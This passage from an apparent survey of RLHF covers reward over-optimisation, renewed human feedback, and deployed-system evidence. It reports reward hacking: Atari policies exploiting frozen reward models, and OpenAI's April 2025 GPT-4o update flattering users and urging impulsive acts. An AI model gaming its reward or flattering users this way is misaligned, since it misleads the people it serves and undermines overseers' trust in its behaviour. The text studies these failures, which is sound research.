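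The trick doesn't work with an exponential tail, where the chance of scoring above $t$ is $e^{-t}$. The same changes would produce a KL divergence of about 5, however high the threshold, because extreme answers are much rarer to begin with.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found distributions close to normal. They then searched for text that the larger model would score extremely highly. A policy that used the best result in 1% of its answers would gain about 0.02 in reward for a KL divergence of 13, a very small gain for so large a divergence. Their search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so worse cases could exist. Capping the reward would prevent this failure but could cause another where extreme outcomes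 matter, as with a trading system's profits and losses.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty provably keeps improving the policy. Yet the gold reward did decline in experiments, even though the reward models tested don't appear to be heavy-tailed. The decline probably happened because errors depend on quality. For example, a reward model might be exactly right about very good and very bad answers but make large random errors on middling ones. Those errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but nearly all the highest-scoring answers will be middling ones that the model overrates. A developer therefore can't rule out over-optimisation just by checking for extreme scores.

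### Errors that the gold model shares

Gold-reward experiments can miss some over-optimisation because the gold model is itself a learned reward model. Gao and colleagues built their gold and learned reward models from the same GPT-3 family, and acknowledged that correlation between reward models could limit how well the results transfer. Eisenstein and colleagues found that when one reward model picked the answers, others from the same pretraining run scored them much higher than reward models from different runs did. A gold model with the same origins as the learned one could therefore show a later and milder decline than an independent judge would. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using a Llama model for the gold reward and Qwen models for the learned ones.

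Using a different model family doesn't remove biases in the original human labels. If the annotators who labelled a gold model's training data overrated confident answers, the gold model probably will too, and growing overconfidence will look like improvement. A gold model trained on labels from the misled judges in Wen and colleagues' study would have shown steady progress.

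## Experiments that renew human feedback during training

While training continues, developers can collect comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour and refit the reward model to them. This should help more with outdated feedback than with a bias that annotators bring to every batch.

### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested renewed feedback on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, hiding each task's built-in reward from the policy. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and chose the one in which better things happened, or declared a tie. Each choice took three to five seconds, and each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. For comparison, the researchers repeated the training with simulated labels, which always favoured the clip that earned more of the hidden reward.

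With 700 human comparisons per robot task, the policies did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, a human label was between half as useful as a simulated label and equally useful. Human labels did clearly better than simulated ones on Ant, a walking robot task. The instructions had asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright, which helped it learn.

Each Atari game used 5,500 human comparisons. On most games, human labels did as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. If random flips alone caused that 40% loss, about 11% of the human labels were flipped. Christiano and colleagues also suspect that contractors disagreed with one another and labelled in bursts, which concentrated the labels on a few stretches of play.

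Two games did not fit the pattern. In Q\*bert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the policy trained on their labels outperformed one trained on the game's own score. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

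The contractors labelled 500 pairs of clips from an untrained policy before each Atari run began. They then labelled at a rate roughly proportional to $5/(T+5)$, where $T$ is the number of frames so far in millions, so the rate had halved by 5 million frames. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, which kept old behaviour from outweighing new behaviour.

To test whether the timing mattered, the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training instead of spreading them out. The labels in this test were simulated, so all of them were correct, but the policies still did badly because the reward model had learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained Pong player misses the ball constantly and rarely scores, so early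 clips probably contain little information about how to win a point.

### Mistakes, misplaced rewards and frozen reward models

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) examined failures more closely in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their policies first imitated an expert's play on nine games and then trained on comparisons. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, with 500 before training and 6,300 spread over 50 million training steps at a similarly falling rate. Half of the 6,300 were due in the first 12 million steps.

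Human annotators returned about every six hours, after the policy had taken another 1.2 million steps. At that pace, a run lasts about ten days. The schedule implies that the annotators made about 560 comparisons on their first return and fewer than 60 on their last.

The annotators made mistakes on 5% to 10% of comparisons. To measure the effect, Ibarz and colleagues added mistakes to simulated labels at various rates. Error rates of 5% to 10% did little harm in most games, as expected when so few labels are flipped at random. They did much more harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. Most pairs of clips from that game contain no reward, so the reward model has to learn from the few that contain one.

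Human labels did about as well as simulated ones in most games, better only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes explain part of the gap in Montezuma's Revenge but not the gaps in Breakout and Pong, where the player uses a paddle to keep a ball in play. The annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes gained by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

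In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators also penalised deaths, which the game's score ignores, and the policy became passive. They tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the player seemed to be heading somewhere new, but this led the policy to repeat the same fruitless movements.

On this schedule, annotators would have returned about 40 times in a run, yet the preference for hitting the ball persisted. The clip format may have made the problem hard to notice. Each clip lasted 1.7 seconds, and annotators were told to judge only what they saw in it, so the dropped ball and the easy hit that followed would often have appeared in different clips.

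#### Reward models that stop learning

Ibarz and colleagues then took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new policies against them from scratch. These reward models had already learned from every label, but the new policies did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The learned reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed, because the policies had found loopholes in the reward model.

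Policies sometimes exploited the reward model in the original runs too, especially when the labels were noisy, but the drops in score were temporary. Once a policy used a loophole often, the loophole appeared in the clips, annotators marked it down, and the refitted reward model stopped rewarding it. The frozen reward models had learned from just as many labels, so the difference came from when people gave the labels.

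Renewing human feedback works when people can recognise the exploit. A game character that runs in circles, for example, looks wrong even in a short clip. But the judges in Wen and colleagues' study were misled, so asking them again would have reinforced the problem.

### Feedback that depends on the learner's current skill

Combining old and new labels is safe only if people would judge the same behaviour the same way at both times. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that people's ratings can change with the learner's skill. Participants recruited online trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same "alright"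 route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary.

Participants rated every step on a slider from −50, the harshest punishment, to 50, the most generous reward. These are their ratings of the first step in the third round:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step tended to earn praise if the dog had been bad before and punishment if it hadn't. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people rate an action by its advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the learner would normally do:

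$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following the current policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the value of following $\pi$ from $s$ onward. Suppose the bad, alright and good routes are worth 0, 6 and 10. The alright route then has an advantage of 6 for a dog that always takes the bad route and −4 for one that always takes the good route. Once a dog always takes the alright route, the advantage is 0, so a trainer's praise should fade as the dog learns that route. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, calls this pattern diminishing returns.

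The formula doesn't fit the experiment exactly. It predicts neutral ratings for a dog whose behaviour was alright and stayed that way, but participants punished that dog at least as much as the one that had got worse. They may have been annoyed that two rounds of training had achieved nothing. The experiment is good evidence that ratings depend on earlier behaviour, but weaker evidence that they measure advantage.

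Ratings that depend on how well a system already performs can make it unlearn what it has been taught. In one demonstration, a trainer taught a robot to stay put near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, and later gave it a single reward for the same behavior. An older algorithm, TAMER, treats ratings as samples of a fixed reward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so it lowered TAMER's estimate of the reward for staying, and the robot moved away.

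MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, uses each rating directly to make the recent action more or less likely, so any praise reinforces that action. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, though one of the paper's authors trained it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) builds on the same idea and treats the human trainer as the critic of the current policy.

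Comparisons avoid much of this problem. If an annotator measures two actions against the same baseline, the baseline cancels:

$$\big(Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)\big) - \big(Q^\pi(s,b) - V^\pi(s)\big) = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,b).$$

For a single written answer with no later steps, $Q$ is just the quality of the answer, which doesn't depend on the policy, so comparisons based on it stay valid as the policy improves. Thumbs-up ratings may not, because users who have got used to a good chatbot may reject an answer that would have pleased them a year earlier. A developer who pooled both years' ratings would then undervalue the newer answers. Comparisons could still shift if annotators changed their criteria, for example by paying more attention to style once most answers were accurate, but the dog experiment doesn't test this.

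### Weekly batches for language models

Chatbot answers take longer to judge than two-second clips, and the large projects have renewed their labels in rounds. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this. Crowdworkers chatted with models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. They made 44,000 helpfulness comparisons with a model before any RLHF, and 52,000 with a version that used an early reward model to pick its best replies, usually from 16 samples. Then, for about five weeks, they chatted with a succession of RLHF models, which Anthropic refreshed roughly weekly, and made another 22,000 comparisons.

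Bai and colleagues refreshed the feedback mainly because reward models became less accurate when both replies were good. They give three possible causes: good replies are harder to tell apart, their scores are closer together, and the early data contain few of them. New comparisons of replies from a better model address only the last cause.

Crowdworkers preferred the models trained with the new data. Bai and colleagues ran a further experiment with the dataset size held fixed, to rule out the possibility that the models had improved only because they had more labels. However, the pool of crowdworkers changed during the project, and the researchers think the pool's quality probably improved. The weekly data also contained no comparisons about harmlessness, so for harmlessness the reward model relied entirely on answers from earlier models.

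Meta renewed its labels on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 1.4 million comparisons, collected in weekly batches over several months, and five successive RLHF versions of the chat model. Before training each version, Meta collected comparisons of answers from the latest one to keep the reward model accurate. The next batch also included answers from the previous version, so annotators tested, at no extra cost, whether the new version was better.

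Meta saw no sign that its reward model was diverging from human preferences, and suggested that the regular updates may have helped. It checked this partly with a second reward model trained on public comparisons, which might share some of the same biases. The final model beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time when GPT-4 was the judge, a smaller lead than Meta's own reward models indicated. Meta didn't report results for a version trained without fresh labels, so it's unclear how much they contributed.

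Renewal can also cause a system to lose skills if new material replaces the old. In the early rounds, Meta trained each version on the previous version's best-scoring answers. The third version was worse at writing rhyming poems than its predecessors. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions and reports, without giving figures, that this fixed the problem.

Fresh comparisons may also become less informative as a model improves. On Meta's helpfulness test, the reward model agreed with annotators 81% of the time when they called one answer significantly better, but only 55% when they called the difference negligible or were unsure. If later versions more often write two good answers, more comparisons will fall into the second group.

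*RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that the data and training details for both projects aren't fully public, so researchers outside these companies can't easily rerun them. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated rounds as effective but slow and expensive.

### Over-optimisation across repeated rounds

Wolf and colleagues used a simulation to separate the effects that these projects combine. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the learned reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

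In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. When the researchers restarted the policy from its original state each round, the gold score of the fourth-round policies stayed positive at the same divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

Training the reward model on the labels from every round worked best. But even a fourth-round reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 labels did better than the first-round one, which also had 1,000. Fresh labels therefore helped even when the number of labels was the same, although this comparison used only four runs instead of the usual eight. Averaging the scores of all the reward models trained so far was no better than using the newest one, at least with the smaller reward models.

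Fresh labels were much less useful to a policy that had already over-optimised. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then, the policy's answers varied so little that training had few alternatives to reinforce. Starting each round partway between the old starting point and the latest policy made progress steadier, but the worst runs still didn't recover. Restarting from the original policy every round was safest, although it discards whatever the policy had learned.

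The Atari policies, by contrast, recovered from their temporary drops without a restart. One possible reason is that their reward model was updated every 100,000 steps, or 500 times per run, so the policy had less time to learn to exploit a loophole. The two studies also used different training algorithms and very different tasks. Wolf and colleagues' gold labels contained no mistakes, so the experiment isolates the effect of outdated feedback and doesn't show how noisy labels build up over several rounds.

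### Updating after every 64 comparisons

If fresher labels are better, developers could update the reward model and policy almost continuously. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared four ways of collecting feedback for a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| Method | Answers compared | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy's | The reward model trains on all the labels, then the policy trains against it |
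| Periodic | The latest policy's, replaced every 25,600 comparisons | Both models retrain from scratch each time |
| Online | The current policy's, chosen at random | Both models change slightly after every 64 comparisons |
| Information-directed | The current policy's, chosen to be informative | As in online, plus a model of uncertainty |

With earlier online methods, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. A developer could go back to a version saved before the collapse, or delay the collapse with a lower learning rate, but both remedies gave worse results than a stable run would have.

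Asghari and colleagues fixed this by adding a small positive number $\epsilon$, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to the training signals for both answers in a pair. The usual signal for the first answer is $p - \tfrac12$, where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that it beats the second. Each pair also enters in reverse order, so the second answer gets $\tfrac12 - p$, and training raises one as strongly as it lowers the other. If $p$ is 0.7, the signals are 0.2 and −0.2, and a nudge of 0.05 changes them to 0.25 and −0.15.

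With the nudge, the online method kept improving at the normal learning rate. A possible explanation is that lowering one answer's probability has to raise the probability of something else, possibly text that nobody has judged. The nudge makes training rely a little more on raising the probability of answers the policy has produced.

Information-directed collection also aims to avoid uninformative questions. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 answers. The reward model has 100 small add-on networks that each predict which answer in a pair would win, and people label the pair on which these predictions vary most. If all 100 networks give an answer a 50% chance, the variance is zero, because they all predict that the pair is close. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, a label will show which half is wrong. For a prompt asking whether a text was positive or negative, the least informative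 pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000. The offline method also benefited from early stopping, because the researchers kept the saved version that did best on a separate set of prompts.

#### Simulated labels and an extrapolated gain

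The preference labels in these runs came from a simulator rather than from people. The simulator was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It picked winners at random according to Bradley–Terry probabilities, so its labels contained errors, mostly on close pairs. But the labels were not affected by fatigue or changing standards, and they arrived immediately. At 64 comparisons per update, 20,000 labels mean about 310 updates, and with human annotators, training would have to wait for labels at each one.

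The same simulator determined the final win rates, so learning its biases would have counted as improvement. The result shows that a policy can learn a fixed judge's preferences from far fewer labels, but not that people would like the resulting answers equally well.

Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold gain, at which one million labels would give the same win rate as one billion labels used offline. They got this figure by extrapolating from curves fitted to each method's win rates. The experiments had only 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison each, so the offline figure is 5,000 times the number of labels available. The projection is also very sensitive to the shape of the curves. For the gain to rise from tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, the offline method's label requirement must grow as roughly the 2.2nd power of the other method's. If the power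 were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

### Choosing which comparisons to request

The tenfold gain came from both frequent updates and better questions, though earlier attempts to choose better questions had disappointed. Christiano and colleagues asked about the clips on which three reward models disagreed most, and on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that the same approach brought no improvement and slowed training, so they chose clips at random. Three reward models may be too few to measure uncertainty well. Random choice may also waste more labels on text than on clips, because a language model often gives the same answer twice in slightly different words.

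Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated a simpler problem, ranking 100 items of fixed quality. Their best method for small and medium comparison budgets uses each round's results to choose the next pairings, as in a chess tournament. It favours evenly matched pairs, which have a high $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the estimated chance that the first item wins. This value is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one item should win 90% of the time. The method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and a Bradley–Terry model with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it.

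The saving would probably be smaller in RLHF, where a reward model has to score new answers instead of ranking a fixed list. The rule also selects pairs that look even without checking whether the items are equally good or the system just knows little about them. If they are equally good, people will find the choice hard, and more labels will add little. The simulation made ties and upsets common in close matches, but it didn't model annotators getting tired of difficult choices.

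Random sampling has a further weakness over a long training run, because annotators can judge only what the policy still produces. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a few early labels can make a good kind of answer look bad. The policy then gives such answers less often, so annotators rarely see them, and the error may go uncorrected for many rounds even if later labels are accurate.

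The proposed remedy is to add a bonus during training for kinds of answer that past comparisons have covered poorly. The bonus for a pair of answers is proportional to $\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}$, where the vector $\psi$ lists the differences between the two answers and the matrix $V$ sums up the pairs compared so far. Suppose 100 past pairs differed only in length and four differed only in politeness. The bonus for a new pair that differs in politeness is about five times that for one that differs in length, since $1/\sqrt{4}$ is five times $1/\sqrt{100}$. The paper reports better results than several rival methods with the same aim. The bonus depends on how many relevant comparisons people have made, not on whether they judged correctly, so it would shrink just as fast if all four politeness labels were wrong.

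## Evidence from deployed systems

A company with a popular chatbot continuously receives human feedback as people click thumbs up or down, choose between two versions of an answer, or stop using the product. Pan and colleagues point out that likes and clicks come from ordinary use, whereas a comparison requires the user to stop and weigh several answers. The volume can also be large. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If one in a thousand of them rated one answer a week, three weeks of ratings would outnumber the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2 over several months.

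Users choose whether to rate an answer, while contractors judge every pair on a list, usually under written instructions. Users also often have a personal stake in the answer, whereas contractors are usually judging answers to someone else's question. Users usually give their rating before finding out whether the advice worked.

Self-selection alone can distort the ratings. Suppose a blunt correction and a flattering answer each satisfy 80% of readers, and 1% of satisfied readers leave a rating. Of the readers who dislike the correction, 5% rate it because they are annoyed, while only 1% of those who dislike the flattering answer rate it because most are merely bored. The correction then gets 44% thumbs up and the flattering answer gets 80%, although both satisfied the same share of readers.

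### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, describes the training in more detail.

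OpenAI trains its updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. It often tests many small changes separately and then combines them into one model. The April update combined several changes, including changes to the use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

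A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores agreement with a user's mistake 0.3 lower than a correction, and the thumbs signal scores it 1 higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, agreement still scores 0.04 lower overall. At 30% of the weight, it scores 0.09 higher. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of agreeing by 0.67 in the first case and by 2.5 in the second. (OpenAI has not published its actual weights.)

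#### Tests before the release

The new model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests. A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test, which OpenAI judges by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, which no release test measured. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

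The A/B test was a weak check on this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and a policy that has learned in training to earn those ratings should do well on such a test.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that the model's behaviour was not what the company wanted. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

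#### Which change was responsible

OpenAI can be confident about what it changed, what its tests showed and what its testers reported. The update as a whole very probably caused the new behaviour, which appeared with the release and led OpenAI to restore the earlier model. But the rollback removed the thumbs signal, the memory changes and the newer data at once, so OpenAI can't tell from it which of them contributed to the behaviour.

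OpenAI said that each change may have contributed, but called this an "early assessment", and said that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly. OpenAI didn't report a direct test, which would involve training versions of the model with different combinations of the changes and measuring sycophancy in each. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight versions. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, policies learned to flatter and mislead users from similar ratings. This makes the thumbs signal a plausible cause, but doesn't show how much it contributed here.

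After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour or personality problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published sycophancy scores for new models. The scores measure a finished model's behaviour but don't show how much its training relied on user ratings.

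OpenAI also said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. Whether that helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI had optimised ChatGPT to increase interaction. People may return to a chatbot because it helped them or because it flatters them, and counting return visits as success does not separate the two.

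### Whether people prefer flattering answers

In experiments, people rate flattering answers higher than critical ones. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The sycophantic replies endorsed the person's actions, and the others disapproved of them.

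Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to return for similar advice. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a disapproving one. They often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or honest, so they didn't seem to notice that it was siding with them.

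The study by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from people disliking disapproval. It also measured what people said they would do, not whether they came back.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to discuss a personal situation briefly with sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot, without labels, and then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Under a three-way version of the Bradley–Terry model, it would beat a typical one of the other two about 71% of the time. This preference is much stronger than the average tilt towards agreement in commissioned comparisons, perhaps because these people were asking about their own lives. Those who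 chose the sycophantic version mostly did so because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

#### Ratings now and satisfaction later

Immediate ratings can miss some of a chatbot's effects, as a longer experiment in the same work shows. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. Compared with people who used the neutral version, those who used the sycophantic version found their conversations more helpful and felt better after them, but reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a fifth of a standard deviation). The two groups spent about as much time with other people.

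The effect is small, and the researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory, so the result needs replicating. If it holds up, a developer who trained on the ratings given after each conversation would favour the chatbot that left people slightly less content elsewhere. The experiment can't show whether people would return to that chatbot by choice, because participants earned a bonus for completing all 12 sessions.

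#### Flattery beyond the usual level

Making chatbots more flattering than they already are doesn't seem to please people more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions. Two hundred people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. Separately, the researchers measured how often each version still answered factual questions correctly after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

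| Instructions to the model | Correct after pressure | Satisfaction compared with "accuracy first" (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – |
| None | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mild flattery | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strong flattery | 8.7% | +0.52 |

People liked the accuracy-first version least, but satisfaction with the other three didn't differ significantly. The satisfaction ratings come from discussions of opinion and the accuracy figures from a separate test, so the results don't show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder. In a second study, 198 people used the same versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ significantly between versions.

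In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that people slightly preferred a chatbot without extra flattery. The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money, some after talking to a chatbot. In the ordinary version, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the person's initial leaning, compared with 77% in a more sycophantic version. People rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and chose it again 1.5 percentage points less often. The last difference could be chance, but the choice took effect for some participants, so it is better evidence than a stated intention.

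The ordinary chatbot in that experiment leaned towards the user's view, but it still improved people's accuracy on problems with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations.

These experiments suggest that people prefer support to criticism, but that the benefit levels off at about the amount of support current models provide. Training a policy on a perfect record of those preferences would do little to make it more supportive than that. Training it against a reward model might still do so, because most of the answers people rated fall in the range where more support was welcome, and the reward model may extrapolate the trend. That would be ordinary over-optimisation, and it could explain how user ratings helped to produce a chatbot whose support many users found excessive. Nobody has tested this explanation on the GPT-4o update.

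### What usage records can show

Records of real conversations cover behaviour that researchers couldn't ethically induce, but they usually lack a control group. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses chat logs from people, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer.

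A gap of this size can arise even if romantic messages have no effect on length. Suppose the user is lonely at a fifth of the moments sampled. At those moments, half of the messages are romantic and 200 more are still to come, while at other moments 5% are romantic and 50 more are still to come. Romantic messages would then be followed by an average of 157 more messages and other messages by 67, entirely because of loneliness. To measure the effect of the chatbot's behaviour, a company could randomly assign some conversations to a version that gently declines romantic talk, and compare their length with that of the rest.

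Reports from individuals have a similar limit. The New York Times investigation summarised by The Decoder identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases justify investigation and added safeguards, but they can't show how often such crises happen, or how many would have occurred anyway among hundreds of millions of users.

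*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) draws on users' comments about ChatGPT's flattery. Some people lost motivation when they realised the praise had been empty, while others credited the chatbot's validation with improving their mental health. People who comment online are not a random sample, so the comments can't establish which reaction is more common.

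A control group helps only if the experiment measures the right outcome. OpenAI's A/B test compared real users of two versions but did not reveal the problem. Counting messages might not have revealed it either, since the number of exchanges in Naveed and Fain's studies did not differ significantly between the accurate and flattering versions.

### Votes on public comparison sites

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks models by Bradley–Terry scores based on visitors' votes. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Developers use the votes as training data and for publicity.

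Hiding the names prevents voters from favouring a brand, but not from favouring a style. In 2024, the site's operators introduced a correction called style control. It adds measured features of the answers, such as length and the use of headings, lists and bold text, to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma \cdot (z_A - z_B)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's score, $z$ lists the style features of an answer, and $\gamma$ is the estimated effect of each feature on votes. Suppose one model wins 57% of its votes against another, which gives it a lead of 0.3 in uncorrected score. If the greater length of its answers accounts for 0.3, the two models have equal scores after the correction.

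The correction for length and formatting is estimated from votes, not from an experiment that varied length and held content fixed. If longer answers win because they explain more, the correction removes some real quality along with the style. It also covers only measured features, so it would leave most of the preference for agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found among Arena voters.

#### Models tuned to win votes

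Critics' best-known example is from April 2025, when Meta's Chatbot Arena entry for Llama 4 Maverick was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version it released to the public. That month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test several private variants and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4.

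Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. The highest of 27 independent scores with normally distributed errors is on average about two standard errors too high, or about 10 points if the standard error is 5 points. When the variants differ, choosing the highest score also selects for whatever wins votes, including style. This is best-of-$n$ optimisation against human voters, applied to whole models instead of single answers.

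Access to the votes was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In their training experiments, raising the share of this data in the training mixture from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from the site's prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

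They interpret this as overfitting to the site, but a model could also improve on these prompts by learning to answer such questions better. An AI judge scores Arena-Hard, so the experiment didn't measure human votes directly. The site's operators disputed parts of the paper. Several of its authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They propose, among other remedies, publishing every variant's score and limiting how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. These rules would reduce selective reporting, but a company could still train a model to please voters.

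### Users' standards rise

The meaning of user ratings also changes over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. In the 14 pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Votes that picked a winner were much steadier, and the stronger model's share of them showed no trend in 2024.

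This supports the earlier suggestion that thumbs ratings go out of date faster than comparisons. Chen and colleagues also found the trend when they followed the same voters over time, so it wasn't only due to stricter people joining the site, although they could identify voters only by network address. Newcomers in 2024 were stricter from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. The trend remained after adjustments for topic and difficulty, but harder questions could still explain part of it because the data don't include the prompt text.

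Rising user standards can hide a model's improvement. Suppose people rejected 15% of an old model's answers last year, and now reject 25% of the old model's answers and 20% of a new model's. The new model is better, but it looks worse if its 20% is compared with last year's 15%. Higher standards raised the old model's rejection rate by 10 points, so last year's users would have rejected only about 10% of the new model's answers.

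Developers can correct for drift in user ratings by continuing to show some users an unchanged model and subtracting the change in its ratings from the change in other models' ratings. When Chen and colleagues adjusted each model's votes by the monthly trend in votes on other models, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The adjustment works whether people have become stricter or their questions harder, as long as the change affects all models about equally. It wouldn't remove a preference for flattery, which affects some answers more than others.

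## What human feedback costs and what cheaper feedback buys

A developer who collects new human feedback during a long run has to pay for it each time. Price estimates for one human label range from less than a cent to well over a dollar, and a specialist's judgment can cost far more. A language model can compare two answers for one or two cents.

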